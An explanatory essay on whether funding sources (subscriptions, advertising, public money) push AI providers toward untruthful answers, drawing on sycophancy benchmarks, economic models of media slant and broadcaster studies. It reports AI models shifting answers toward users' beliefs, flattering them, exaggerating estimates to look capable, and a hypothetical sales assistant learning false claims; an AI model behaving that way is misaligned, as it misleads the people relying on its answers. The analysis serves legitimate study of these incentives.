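# Do market-driven and public-mandate AI providers face different pressures on truthfulness?

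## Who pays for AI answers, and what truthfulness means

A large part of the world now looks things up by asking AI chatbots, which answer in ordinary language. Faisal reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) that OpenAI's ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion weekly users and that roughly one in twelve of them pays. Advertisers, businesses that build the model into their own products, governments and investors cover the rest of the cost. Taxes or grants fund a handful of smaller systems.

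People mostly ask questions because they do not know the answer, so they may not notice when the answer is slanted. A company that needs subscribers may have reason to please them, and a laboratory that needs a ministry's money may have reason to please the ministry. Whether and how much these incentives change what AI systems tell people is an empirical question, and much of the evidence comes from older trades that also sell or supply information.

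A market-driven provider gets its money from sales, subscriptions or advertising. A public-mandate provider gets most of its money from the state or a compulsory fee, and a law or charter gives it a public duty. A nonprofit provider may earn money but may not distribute profits to owners. Real organisations do not always fit neatly into one category. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its revenue still comes from customers, so it counts as market-driven.

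### What counts as a truthful answer

Doctors and supplement sellers are both asked whether vitamin C prevents colds, a question researchers have debated for decades. *Vitamin C for Preventing and Treating the Common Cold* (Douglas and Hemilä, 2005) drew on 55 comparative studies from a 65-year period to update the Cochrane Review, a systematic summary of medical trials. The trial evidence is now fairly clear. A later clinical review, *Vitamin C*, reports that daily doses above 200 mg do not reduce the number of colds in the general population. Colds are slightly shorter in people who take it regularly, and *Market analysis of vitamin C-containing dietary supplements in Germany and the USA* puts the reduction at about 8% for adults and 14% for children.

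A good answer would be roughly "almost certainly not for most people, though daily tablets may shorten colds a little and may prevent some in people under extreme physical strain." That answer is true and about as confident as the trials justify.

Suppose the chatbot instead replies that an ordinary person has no chance at all of catching fewer colds. That conclusion agrees with the trials but is too certain, because trials can show that an effect is close to zero without ruling out a small one.

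A third reply is simply yes. Linus Pauling, a Nobel laureate, concluded from randomised trials that vitamin C prevented and alleviated colds, and he popularised the idea in the 1970s. He campaigned for it with apparent conviction. But he was wrong about prevention in the general population, and his sincerity doesn't help anyone who acts on that belief.

The last reply is the most awkward: "In five trials, vitamin C cut the number of colds by 52%." This is correct, but it leaves out that the 598 participants were marathon runners, skiers and soldiers on subarctic exercises. An office worker who hears only the 52% figure will probably buy the tablets, and a fact-checker rating the sentence true or false will rate it true.

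These replies differ in accuracy, calibration and truthfulness. Accuracy is how often a source's claims are correct. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a source gives a thousand claims a probability of 80%, about 800 of them should prove right. A source that is right 800 times in a thousand but always professes certainty is 80% accurate but poorly calibrated. Truthfulness means saying what the evidence available to the source supports, including how uncertain it is. A truthful source can be wrong if its evidence is misleading, and a source can be perfectly accurate without being truthful, as in the 52% reply.

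In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish a narrow sense of truthfulness, in which a system avoids stating falsehoods, from a broad one, in which it also avoids misleading people with true statements, is well calibrated, and is open about the limits of its knowledge. The definition above is close to their broad sense. They prefer the narrow sense for rules because, they reasonably argue, the broad one is too vague to enforce. But the narrow standard would allow the 52% reply, and selective truth is what one would expect from a provider with something to sell and a reputation to protect. As they acknowledge, a system that never states anything would also meet the narrow standard.

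Honesty is a separate standard, which Evans and colleagues define as asserting only what one believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes dishonesty, stating what one believes to be false, from incompetence, stating a falsehood one believes to be true. It adds that researchers often cannot tell what a model believes, and in those cases honesty has no working definition. Evans and colleagues also warn that if training rewards both honesty and a convenient falsehood, the easiest way for a system to earn both rewards is to believe the falsehood. Asking whether the available evidence supports an answer avoids having to determine what the model believes.

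Evans and colleagues also define an AI "lie" as a false statement selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. This definition doesn't depend on intention, which makes it useful for asking how income affects truthfulness. A sales assistant trained on completed purchases could come to make false claims that increase sales, even if nobody at the company wanted to deceive anyone.

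### Sycophancy, and why its measures disagree

Sycophancy is shifting an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear, beyond what the evidence supports. An answer can still vary with the user's circumstances when the evidence does. For example, a soldier about to train in the Arctic should get a different answer about vitamin C from an office worker, because the trial evidence differs for the two. But if the office worker adds "I'm sure it works for me", the answer should stay much the same.

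Atwell and colleagues measure sycophancy by comparing the model with a Bayesian reasoner, who revises probabilities by the rules of probability theory. They count as sycophancy only the part of the model's shift that goes beyond what that reasoner would make on the same evidence. Suppose a model puts the chance that vitamin C prevents ordinary colds at 5%. The user's conviction that it does is weak evidence and might justify 6%. If the model moves to 40%, 34 of the 35 points are sycophancy. The method works even when nobody knows the right answer, but someone has to decide how large a shift the evidence justifies.

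Most researchers measure something simpler, and they do not all measure the same thing. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers published from 2023 to 2026 and sorted the behaviours they called sycophancy. Forty-four papers covered models abandoning a correct factual answer for the user's wrong one, 30 covered open agreement with the user's opinions, and 12 covered praise for the user's abilities or work. Only 16 covered models favouring the user's opinion indirectly, through framing, hedging or leaving out alternatives. The kind of slant in the 52% reply is therefore among the less studied, partly because a reversed factual answer is much easier to score.

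How sycophantic a model appears depends on which behaviour is tested. SycEval, which tests whether models yield when a user disputes a factual answer, ranked Google's Gemini as the most sycophantic model tested. ELEPHANT ranked Gemini as the least. It uses requests for personal advice to test whether models protect the user's self-image too much, for example by approving of conduct that most people would call wrong. Ye and colleagues see no contradiction, since a model can stick to correct arithmetic when challenged and still tell people they were right to shout at their sister. This difference also matters when judging companies' claims about sycophancy. OpenAI reported changes to reduce it when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, but the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT.

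Even a single sycophancy benchmark can measure several different things. *PARROT* (2025), which introduces its own sycophancy test, reports that scores on the separate parts of Syco-bench correlate only weakly, below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It also reports that SycEval's overall sycophancy rate of about 58% consists mostly of models changing a wrong answer to a right one under pressure. A model that changes its answer merely because someone objected has a real weakness, but these changes leave the user better informed, so the overall rate is an odd measure of untruthfulness. In their survey of researchers, Ye and colleagues treated a change from wrong to right as the opposite of sycophancy.

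The wording of a test also affects its results. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) recounts that Laban and colleagues asked ten models a bare "are you sure?" after classification tasks, and the models changed their answers 46% of the time. Other researchers have found that phrasing the user's view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes the measured rate. Newer tests try to address some of these problems. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labelled each user claim for validity, stakes and openness to debate, so that a grader would not penalise a model for agreeing with someone who was right.

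Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours. Although 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, the experts' ratings of particular behaviours diverged so much that the reliability of a single expert's judgement was 0.18, where 1 would mean that experts were interchangeable. Most (88.7%) agreed that the main cause is preference training, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that people rate highly.

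All this limits what we can conclude about funding. A finding that a public model is "less sycophantic" than a commercial one means little unless both were tested the same way, and even then it applies only to the behaviour tested. Short tests may also understate sycophancy. Ye and colleagues cite Anthropic's usage data, in which Claude's rate of sycophancy was 18% in conversations where the user pushed back and 9% in the others.

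### Who pays, who asks and who gains

AI providers in 2026 have at least seven sources of income, and many combine several. The table gives a current example of each. The last column lists who would have a motive to welcome a slanted answer, but this is not evidence that any provider has given one.

| Source of income | Example | Who pays | Who uses the answer | Who would gain from a slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
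| Subscriptions | ChatGPT's 100 million paying subscribers | The user, or the user's employer | The subscriber | The provider, if agreeable answers keep people paying |
| Advertising | ChatGPT Ads | Advertisers | People on the free service | The advertiser whose product looks better |
| Business contracts | Anthropic's large corporate customers | Companies | Their staff and their customers | The company, when its own customers are asking |
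| Government contracts | US Defense Department awards to AI companies | A government agency | Officials, sometimes the public | The agency or its political leaders |
| Investor capital | Anthropic's share sale | Shareholders | All the provider's users | Shareholders, if pleasing answers speed up growth |
| Public appropriations | Apertus, a Swiss model | Taxpayers | Researchers and the public | The government of the day |
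| Grants | US National Science Foundation award to the Allen Institute for AI | A foundation or public agency | Researchers and the public | The funder, if its programme or cause looks better |

The payer and the user are the same person only with a personal subscription. This removes the third party with something to sell, but the subscriber still wants to hear good news.

OpenAI began showing adverts in ChatGPT in February 2026. By the end of August they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reported a rate of $3 billion by early December, though that figure followed the Cyber Monday shopping peak and may not last. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counted more than 100,000 advertisers,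 so few can have much individual leverage over OpenAI.

Business income is more concentrated. More than 1,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $1 million in the year to September 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*), but the five largest supplied about a quarter of its revenue (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Usage-based sales made up 80% of revenue in the first half of the year, and much of the company's revenue comes without a long-term commitment, so customers can often cut their spending at short notice. This can encourage truthfulness, because a firm that uses a model to write software finds out fairly soon whether the software runs. But the same firm might demand less accuracy from a model that tells customers how good the firm's products are.

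The Defense Department's mid-2025 awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI were worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic has since been in a legal fight with the department, now renamed the Department of War. Investors provide far more money. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, the largest IPO in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

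Public and charitable funding is tiny by comparison. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025, funded largely with public money. The National Science Foundation awarded the nonprofit Allen Institute $75 million that August, and the chipmaker Nvidia added $77 million, so the public grant came with a commercial partner.

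### Why look at broadcasters, rating agencies and weather services

Chatbots are too new to have a long record under different kinds of funding, but some other suppliers of information have one. Their users, like chatbot users, cannot fully check information when they receive it. A television viewer cannot verify a report from a war zone, an investor cannot audit every company whose bonds are for sale, and nobody can check a rain forecast in advance.

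Each trade has also had more than one source of funding. In Britain, the BBC is funded mainly by a compulsory licence fee, while ITV has sold advertising since 1955. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay, first sold their ratings to investors, then began charging the borrowers instead around 1970. In the United States, Congress funds the National Weather Service, while private companies such as AccuWeather sell forecasts and advertising.

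None of the three perfectly matches a chatbot that tailors its answer to one person. A broadcaster sends the same words to everyone, so viewers who know the subject can catch errors that others would miss. Evans and colleagues point out that a conversational system could deceive only the people who know least about a topic and tell experts the truth, so nobody well informed would see the falsehood.

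Under the modern arrangement, borrowers pay for their own credit ratings and may want them to be flattering, but the investors who read the ratings usually want them to be right. A sycophantic chatbot flatters its reader, who may not want to complain.

Weather forecasters face the strictest check, because anyone can compare a forecast with the next day's weather. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job or whether vitamin C is worth the money may never get such a clear result, and a private conversation leaves no public record for others to score.

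## Why a source that wants to be believed may shade the truth

People who cannot check an answer have few clues about how far to trust its source, and one of them is whether the answer fits what they already believe. A source that knows this may have reason to shift its answers toward those beliefs, even if nobody pays it to flatter anyone. Economists have formally modeled this incentive, first for newspapers and now for AI assistants. These models prove only what follows from their assumptions, but they can show which features of a provider's situation should matter, such as who judges it and how often the truth comes out.

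### Agreement as a sign of quality

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) gives the example of a newspaper reporting that scientists have achieved cold fusion. A reader who thinks this very unlikely will reasonably conclude that the newspaper is careless, because careless newspapers print more false stories. An editor with sound evidence might therefore hesitate to publish the story.

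In a simpler example, a driver hears a rattle and thinks there is an 80% chance it comes from the exhaust and a 20% chance it comes from the gearbox. The driver asks a source that is equally likely to be good or weak. A good source's finding is always right, while a weak source's is right 70% of the time, whichever part is at fault.

If both kinds of source report what they find, the driver should expect a good one to name the exhaust 80% of the time. A weak one will name it when the exhaust is at fault and its finding is right (0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56), or when the gearbox is at fault and its finding is wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06). That makes 62%. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, then gives the chance that the source is good:

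After "exhaust": 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.62) ≈ 56%

After "gearbox": 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.38) ≈ 34%

The driver only wants to know what is wrong with the car. Even so, a weak source that finds a gearbox fault can raise its standing from 34% to 56% by saying the fault is in the exhaust.

It can't do this every time. If weak sources never named the gearbox, any source that did name it would have to be good, and a weak source would gain by naming it too. Gentzkow and Shapiro show that these pressures balance when a weak source names the exhaust exactly as often as a good one does, which here is 80% of the time. Write θ for the driver's initial confidence and π for the weak source's accuracy. The share of gearbox findings that a weak source turns into exhaust answers is then

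(2θ − 1)(1 − π) / [θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π] = 0.18 / 0.38 ≈ 47%.

At that point either answer leaves the driver's trust at 50%, so the source no longer gains anything from the distortion. But a driver whose gearbox really is failing now hears so from a weak source only 37% of the time, down from 70%. (Gentzkow and Shapiro keep θ below π, so that even a source known to be weak could change the user's mind. The example breaks that rule, but the arithmetic works the same way.)

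Now suppose that a mechanic sometimes looks under the car. Good sources are never wrong, so a source that turns out to be wrong must be weak, and its reputation falls to zero. If a source turns out to be right, its reputation rises to 59%, whichever part it named. A weak source that had no opinion before it investigated is 70% confident in the gearbox after a gearbox finding. If the mechanic always looks, that source does best by reporting what it found.

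When the mechanic looks only some of the time, the source has to weigh the two cases. Let μ be the chance that the truth comes out, and suppose the source's payoff rises in proportion to the driver's trust. Starting from truthful reporting, the gain from switching a gearbox finding to "exhaust" is

(1 − μ) × (0.56 − 0.34) − μ × (0.70 − 0.30) × 0.59,

which falls to zero when μ is about 48%. So in this example a weak source stays truthful if the driver learns the truth about half the time. Below that, it shades some of its answers, and it shades more of them as the chance of discovery falls.

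Rival sources can check a source's reports. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, independently owned competitors report the truth about a story that another source broke because their own reputations depend on it, and the first source distorts less as the number of competitors grows. If one owner controls all the sources, the others confirm the original report whether or not it is true, so adding more of them has no effect. By the same reasoning, a second chatbot built on the same underlying AI model would be a poor check on the first.

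Gentzkow and Shapiro also offer some evidence. New York Times sports editors who predicted American football results from 1994 to 2000 did not favour the city's two teams overall, although local readers would presumably have liked them to. This fits the theory, because the results came in within days. But the evidence comes from one newspaper, on a subject where readers expect to be disappointed. They found too that television coverage of Bush and Gore before the 2000 election was more even-handed in more competitive markets, but those markets differ from others in many ways, so competition may not be the cause.

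Perhaps the most useful result for policy is that the distortion can also hurt the source. Users know that weak sources shade their answers, so they value all answers less. When good sources are rare, a weak source would earn more if somebody could force it to report truthfully. A promise to do so isn't enough, because once the source has a finding that users won't like, it is better off breaking the promise.

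### When readers like to be agreed with

The driver in the example wanted the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, ask what happens when readers also enjoy having their beliefs confirmed. A newspaper receives some data d, adds a slant s and prints the result, n = d + s. A reader who believes b and pays a price P gets satisfaction of

u − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P,

where u is the basic value of reading the news, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant and φ measures how much the reader dislikes being contradicted. If all readers share the same belief, a newspaper with no competitors does best by printing a weighted average of the belief and the data:

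n = [φ / (φ + χ)] × b + [χ / (φ + χ)] × d.

Suppose readers believe crime rose by 10%, the data show 4%, and the two dislikes are equally strong. The newspaper will give the impression of a 7% rise, and it can do so without printing a false number. Mullainathan and Shleifer have in mind a newspaper that leaves out inconvenient facts, much as the vitamin C reply mentioned a 52% reduction but not the marathon runners.

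In this model, a second newspaper wouldn't win readers by printing 4%, because readers like 7% better. Competition drives the price down to zero (the model ignores printing costs), but both newspapers still print 7%. The slant disappears only if φ is zero, meaning that readers don't mind contradiction, and then it disappears for a monopolist too.

The result changes when readers disagree with one another. Suppose their beliefs run evenly from a 10% fall in crime to a 10% rise, while the data show no change. A single newspaper serving everybody aims at the middle and reports no change. Two newspapers slant in opposite directions, because readers will pay more for a newspaper they strongly prefer. One slants towards a 15% fall and the other towards a 15% rise, each 1.5 times as far from zero as the most extreme readers' beliefs. With the same equal weights, they print figures halfway between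 the data and those points, a fall of 7.5% and a rise of 7.5%. The average reader is worse informed than with a single newspaper, but someone who reads both can recover the whole picture, because each prints the facts that the other leaves out.

That remedy probably works less well for chatbots. Newspapers with different audiences slant in opposite directions, but two chatbots talking to the same person would both slant towards that person's belief, so asking the second would do little to correct the first.

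Whether competition helps therefore depends partly on what people want from a source. Ordinary behaviour makes this hard to determine, because a conservative who reads a conservative newspaper may enjoy agreeing with it or may think it is more accurate. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) separated the two motives in experiments with more than 7,000 American voters. They told participants that the Congressional Budget Office expected a $15 minimum wage to lift 900,000 people out of poverty and eliminate 1.4 million jobs. Some participants learned that the Boston Herald had reported only the job losses, and others that it had reported both figures. Everyone could then sign up for a newsletter of the Herald's articles.

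The one-sided report cut sign-ups among Biden voters by 8.6 percentage points, from 18.1%, but made no detectable difference among Trump voters. A second experiment reversed the slant, using a Republican healthcare bill. Sign-ups fell by 5.2 points among Trump voters, from 19.1%, and by a statistically insignificant 2.6 points among Biden voters.

Both groups recognised the one-sided reporting as less accurate, but they didn't turn away from both kinds of slant, as people who cared only about accuracy would have. Neither group rushed to sign up for slant in its own favour, though, which suggests they didn't care only about agreement. Chopra and colleagues estimate that accuracy and agreement matter about equally. The balance could be quite different for a driver with a failing gearbox, who has more to lose from a wrong answer than a newsletter subscriber does.

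The evidence on AI so far is mixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that users clearly prefer unconditional validation, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports little evidence that market forces make sycophancy more distorting.

### When users check only the surprising answers

Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model AI assistants specifically. In their model, sycophancy arises because of which answers users choose to check, even though nobody rewards agreement through training or payment.

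A company advertises its assistant's best result, perhaps a 96% score on graduate-level mathematics. A user with a question about building costs learns little from that score. The user knows how precise the assistant would be on building costs if it were as good as advertised, but also knows that it may be worse. The company wants the user to believe the assistant is as good as advertised, because a user who becomes convinced that it isn't will leave.

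Cheng and Reshidi measure an assistant's precision from 0 to 1, as the weight its evidence deserves relative to the user's initial expectation. Suppose the user expects a house extension to cost £100,000 and the assistant's evidence points to £120,000. An assistant with a precision of 0.8 should move 80% of the way towards the evidence and answer £116,000. An assistant with a precision of 0.5 has noisier evidence, so it should move only halfway and answer £110,000. Both answers are truthful, but more precise assistants give answers further from the user's expectation on average, so an answer close to that expectation is a sign of low precision.

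Call the advertised precision H and the precision on the user's topic, the domain precision, L. Here H is 0.8 and L is 0.5. Let t be the distance from the user's expectation to the assistant's honest estimate (£10,000 in the example) and r the distance to the answer it gives. The answer is sycophantic if r is smaller than t, and exaggerated if r is larger. The company chooses in advance how its assistant will turn honest estimates into answers, and it chooses the policy that minimises a loss with three parts:

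Loss = K + D × E[c] + E[c × (r − t)²] / (2v).

E[ ] means the average over all the answers the assistant might give, and c is the chance that the user checks an answer. This chance may depend on how surprising the answer is.

K measures how different the assistant's usual spread of answers is from that of an assistant as good as advertised. It is the relative entropy between the two distributions, which is zero only when they match. If the assistant's answers cluster too closely around what users expect, the clustering shows that the assistant is not as good as advertised, even if nobody checks the answers.

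D is the average damage from a check when the assistant has been truthful. Truthful answers still cause damage because the assistant's honest estimates are less precise than advertised, so they tend to land further from the truth, and a check reveals this. The last part is the extra damage from a check when the assistant has moved its answer, and it grows with the square of the move. Here v is how widely the truth varies around an answer of the advertised quality.

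The damage from checking a truthful answer depends only on the two precisions:

D = ½ [x − 1 − ln x], where x = (1 − L) / (1 − H).

With precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, x is 2.5 and D is about 0.29, measured in log odds that the assistant is as good as advertised. A fall of 0.29 would take a user from even odds to a belief of about 43%, which is fairly mild. But bolder advertising makes every check riskier for the company. If it had advertised a precision of 0.95, D would be 3.35, and a fall of that size would take the same user from even odds to about 3%.

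Suppose the user checks every answer with the same probability. The company then can't affect the middle part of the loss, so it weighs only the other two. It wants its answers to look as bold as advertised, without moving them so far that checks reveal large errors. Cheng and Reshidi prove that the company's best policy is to multiply the distance between each honest estimate and the user's expectation by a constant factor. If nobody checks, the factor is √(H/L), or 1.26 in the example, and the £110,000 estimate becomes about £112,600. If the user checks everything, the factor falls to 1.09 and the answer to £110,900.

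The stretch factor never falls to 1. A very small stretch makes the assistant look slightly more capable, and the error it adds is the square of a very small number, so the benefit at first always exceeds the harm. This is why, as Cheng and Reshidi show, no pattern of checking makes truthful reporting the best policy. But frequent checks were enough in the driver's case, because a source that must say either "exhaust" or "gearbox" cannot be slightly untruthful.

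The two models also differ on which way a source will lean, again because they involve different kinds of answer. When there are two possible answers, a good source names the likelier one more often than a weak source does, so a source can look good by giving the answer people expect. A good source's numerical estimates stray further from expectations than a weak source's, which makes bold estimates look like a sign of quality. A chatbot answers both kinds of question, so an incentive to look reliable might lead it to agree too readily about whether something is true and to overstate how large it is.

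But most people probably check surprising answers more than ones they expected, so answers close to the user's expectation are safer for the company. In the formal model, the company still imitates the answers of an assistant as good as advertised, but it discounts each one by a factor of e^(−Dc). When D is 0.29, an answer that the user always checks gets about three-quarters of the weight of one that the user never checks.

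If this discount is strong enough, it outweighs the company's wish to look bold, and the company pulls some answers towards what the user already believes. Cheng and Reshidi give a condition that guarantees this. For precisions of 0.5 and 0.8, the condition holds if users check the least surprising answers less than about 19% of the time and the checking rate climbs steeply towards 100% as answers become more surprising. The condition isn't necessary, so other checking habits may produce sycophancy too.

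Another case has a bigger gap, with a domain precision of 0.3 and an advertised precision of 0.97. When users check a quarter of all answers at random, the assistant exaggerates everything by about 19%. When the checking rate instead starts at zero for expected answers and rises towards a quarter for surprising ones, the assistant turns about 85% of its honest estimates into sycophantic answers. It still exaggerates the most surprising estimates, because the checking rate has levelled off by that point and a bolder answer is hardly more likely to be checked.

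Cheng and Reshidi conclude that more checking does not solve the problem, because checking every answer equally only replaces flattery with exaggeration. They are right in principle but rather pessimistic about how large the problem is. In the example, checking everything reduces the exaggeration from 26% to 9%. With an advertised precision of 0.99, their formula gives a reduction from 41% to 1%, an error few users would mind. An auditor who samples answers at random removes most of the distortion. It is important that the choice of what to check does not depend on the answer, because users who investigate only what annoys them can create distortion.

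The theory also predicts that sycophancy should be worst on topics where the assistant has an intermediate level of information. It should fade when the assistant is nearly as good on a topic as advertised, because a check then reveals little. It should also fade when the assistant has almost no information, because its honest answers would all be close to the user's expectation and it must spread them out to look competent. Cheng and Reshidi point to a finding that AI models adopt a user's wrong answer more often in international law than in elementary mathematics. This fits the theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that models are more confident in their mathematics answers and so less likely to change them.

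### What the theory takes for granted

Cheng and Reshidi take users' checking habits as given and offer no data on them. A perfectly rational user might check surprising answers less than expected ones. In their model, surprising answers are more likely to come from an assistant that is as good as advertised, so they need less checking if all errors of the same size do equal harm. Checking surprising answers more often makes sense only if the stakes rise quickly enough as answers become more surprising. For example, an employee who will be blamed only for departing from the existing plan should check the answers that recommend departing from it.

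The company also has to commit publicly to its policy, and users have to know what the policy is. Cheng and Reshidi defend the first assumption by arguing that a company sets its assistant's habits during training and cannot reconsider them for each question, which seems fair. The assumption that users know those habits is much less plausible, and K, the part of the loss that drives exaggeration, depends on it.

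Users in the model are also right on average before they ask, so we can learn little from it about someone who firmly holds a false belief, the person most critics of sycophancy worry about. The paper also doesn't show that any company has chosen a policy for these reasons. A company could arrive at such a policy by accident if it kept whichever training changes stopped users from leaving, but that would need separate evidence.

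### Would a public-mandate provider do the same?

Gentzkow and Shapiro's argument applies to any source that does better when others think it is good, whether or not it makes a profit. That includes a broadcaster that wants Parliament to renew its licence fee and a university laboratory applying for another grant. Market-driven and public-mandate providers may differ, though, in whose opinion matters to them. Gentzkow and Shapiro place their work among models in which people skew their reports towards the existing beliefs of whoever decides their rewards, as a worker might when reporting to a manager. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions depends on its users' opinion, while a publicly funded provider may depend on the opinion of a ministry or a grant panel, which could give it less reason to flatter the public and more reason to flatter officials.

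In their model, a duty to serve everyone offers some protection against shading the truth. If half of a source's users lean one way and half lean equally strongly the other way, its overall standing is the same whichever answer it gives, because the half that expected the answer trusts it more and the other half trusts it less. Even a small chance that the truth will come out is then enough to make it report truthfully. A national broadcaster with a politically mixed audience is reasonably close to this case, but a chatbot isn't, whoever funds it, because it talks to each person separately and can agree with all of them.

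Making the service free wouldn't remove the problem that Mullainathan and Shleifer describe. In their model, a monopoly newspaper chooses the slant that readers find most satisfying, then charges as much as it can. The managers of a free public assistant would choose the same slant if they aimed for the highest user satisfaction. To do better, they would have to aim for something else, such as accuracy.

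A public provider would have the same incentive to shade the truth as the source in Cheng and Reshidi's model if it advertised an impressive headline score and needed to keep its users. Either kind of provider could weaken that incentive by publishing how reliable its assistant is on each topic, since users would then already know what the distortion is meant to hide. A charter could require a public provider to publish this, while a market-driven provider would do so only voluntarily or if a regulator or large customer insisted.

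Depending on an audience can also keep a source truthful. *Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014) surveys models in which a media owner wants both profit and influence over what the audience does, such as how they vote. Slanted news is less useful, so it loses audience. The owner therefore slants more when the political goal matters more, and less when each audience member brings in more money. A provider whose budget doesn't depend on how many people use it has little to lose by slanting. Its truthfulness depends more on whether the people in charge want anything besides accurate answers, and on how much outsiders can influence them.

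Public providers may also change what their commercial rivals do. *Strategic Complementarities in a Model of Commercial Media Bias* (2023) presents a model in which one outlet's investment in quality encourages others to invest, so a well-funded public broadcaster can make commercial content less friendly to advertisers and closer to what audiences want. When audiences want confirmation, that content may not be more truthful. But if public AI systems raised the quality of commercial ones in this way, comparing their answers would understate what the public money had achieved, because part of the improvement would appear in the commercial answers.

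## Public and commercial broadcasters compared

Public and commercial television channels have competed for the same viewers for decades, so researchers can compare what people learn from each. Most comparisons favour the public channels, though the gap varies greatly between countries. But these studies measure what viewers know and which subjects the channels cover, which is only indirect evidence on truthfulness. Newspapers and magazines provide more direct evidence that income changes what an outlet publishes.

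### What each kind of income rewards

Suppose a channel has a free half-hour in the evening. It could air a program explaining a pension reform, which 500,000 people would watch closely, or one covering a celebrity trial, which two million would leave on while cooking dinner.

A channel funded by advertising will probably choose the trial, because advertisers pay to reach viewers and care little about how closely those viewers follow the story. For a subscription channel, the pension report is the better choice if the 500,000 would cancel without programmes like it and nobody subscribes for the trial. Subscriptions reward whatever some people value enough to pay for, which could be careful reporting or commentary that confirms their politics.

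A broadcaster with a compulsory licence fee collects the same money that evening either way. But it needs the public to keep accepting the fee, so it has reason to offer something for everyone, perhaps including the trial. A broadcaster that parliament funds from the general budget needs a mass audience less and could leave the trial to its commercial rivals. Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2012) draw a similar contrast in *Auntie Knows Best?* but call it pure conjecture, and their comparison doesn't separate the two kinds of public money. Both kinds give politicians some power over the broadcaster.

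Many public broadcasters also earn commercial income. Among the six that Soroka and colleagues studied, those in Italy and South Korea relied on it most.

### What regular viewers know

In 2010 Soroka and colleagues surveyed about 750 to 1,200 people in each of six countries. They asked 10 to 16 questions about current events. Some covered "hard" news, such as what the Copenhagen Summit was about, and others "soft" news, such as why Tiger Woods had stopped playing in golf tournaments.

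People who watch public news might do better simply because well-informed people choose it. To reduce this problem, Soroka and colleagues used each person's age, education, interest in the news and use of newspapers and radio to estimate their chance of watching public news at least five days a week, known as a propensity score. They then compared people who watched that often with people who didn't but had similar scores. They did the same for commercial news.

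The table gives the estimated effect of frequent viewing on overall knowledge, in standard deviations. The last column is the public figure minus the commercial one, calculated before rounding. This difference is only a rough guide because the two figures come from separate comparisons.

| Country | Public news | Commercial news | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | +0.31 | −0.30 | +0.60 |
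| Norway | +0.47 | +0.12 | +0.35 |
| Japan | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.22 |
| Canada | +0.22 | +0.07 | +0.15 |
| South Korea | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.04 |
| Italy | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.25 |

An effect of 0.47 would move a Norwegian from the 50th percentile to about the 68th, which is a lot for a nightly news programme. None of the Italian or South Korean effects differs reliably from zero. The Canadian result is fragile, because an ordinary regression on the same data found no significant benefit from watching public news.

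The British gap is the largest, but there are reasons to doubt its size. Watching ITV's news can hardly make people forget things. Soroka and colleagues suggest that it may take time away from better sources, or that less informed people choose ITV in the first place. If the matching didn't remove the tendency of less informed people to choose ITV, it probably didn't remove the tendency of well-informed people to choose the BBC either. The soft-news answers also give reason to doubt the gap's size. BBC viewers did better even on celebrities and sport, where ITV viewers should have done well if they had merely learned about different subjects.

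Britain also has Channel 4, which is state-owned but gets most of its income from advertising. Frequent viewers of its news scored 0.08 higher than similar people who watched less. This difference falls between those for the BBC and ITV, but it is too small to distinguish from zero. The result fits the idea that advertising income matters even when a broadcaster is publicly owned.

Soroka and colleagues found that public broadcasters' advantage over commercial news tended to be larger where the public broadcaster got more of its revenue from public money, had a larger share of the audience, and was legally more independent of government. They measured independence with 13 indicators, such as who appoints and dismisses the broadcaster's executives. Italy's RAI scored lowest on independence and had the worst result. South Korea's public broadcaster was an exception to the audience-share pattern.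 It drew about a quarter of all viewers but had no advantage.

Six countries are too few to confirm any of these links statistically, as Soroka and colleagues acknowledge, and South Korea had no independence score. Norway and Britain also did well on all three measures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of secure public money from that of legal independence. Still, it suggests that we learn little from knowing a provider is public unless we also know who can cut its budget and who can dismiss its managers.

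### Following the same viewers over time

A panel study questions the same people repeatedly, so it can take account of what they knew beforehand. *Does Public Service TV and the Intensity of the Political Information Environment* (Strömbäck, 2017) used a panel study that followed 2,281 Swedes through four surveys in 2014. Each of the last three surveys asked six questions about events that had happened since the previous one, so nobody could have known the answers at the start. Respondents had 20 seconds for each question, to stop them searching the web.

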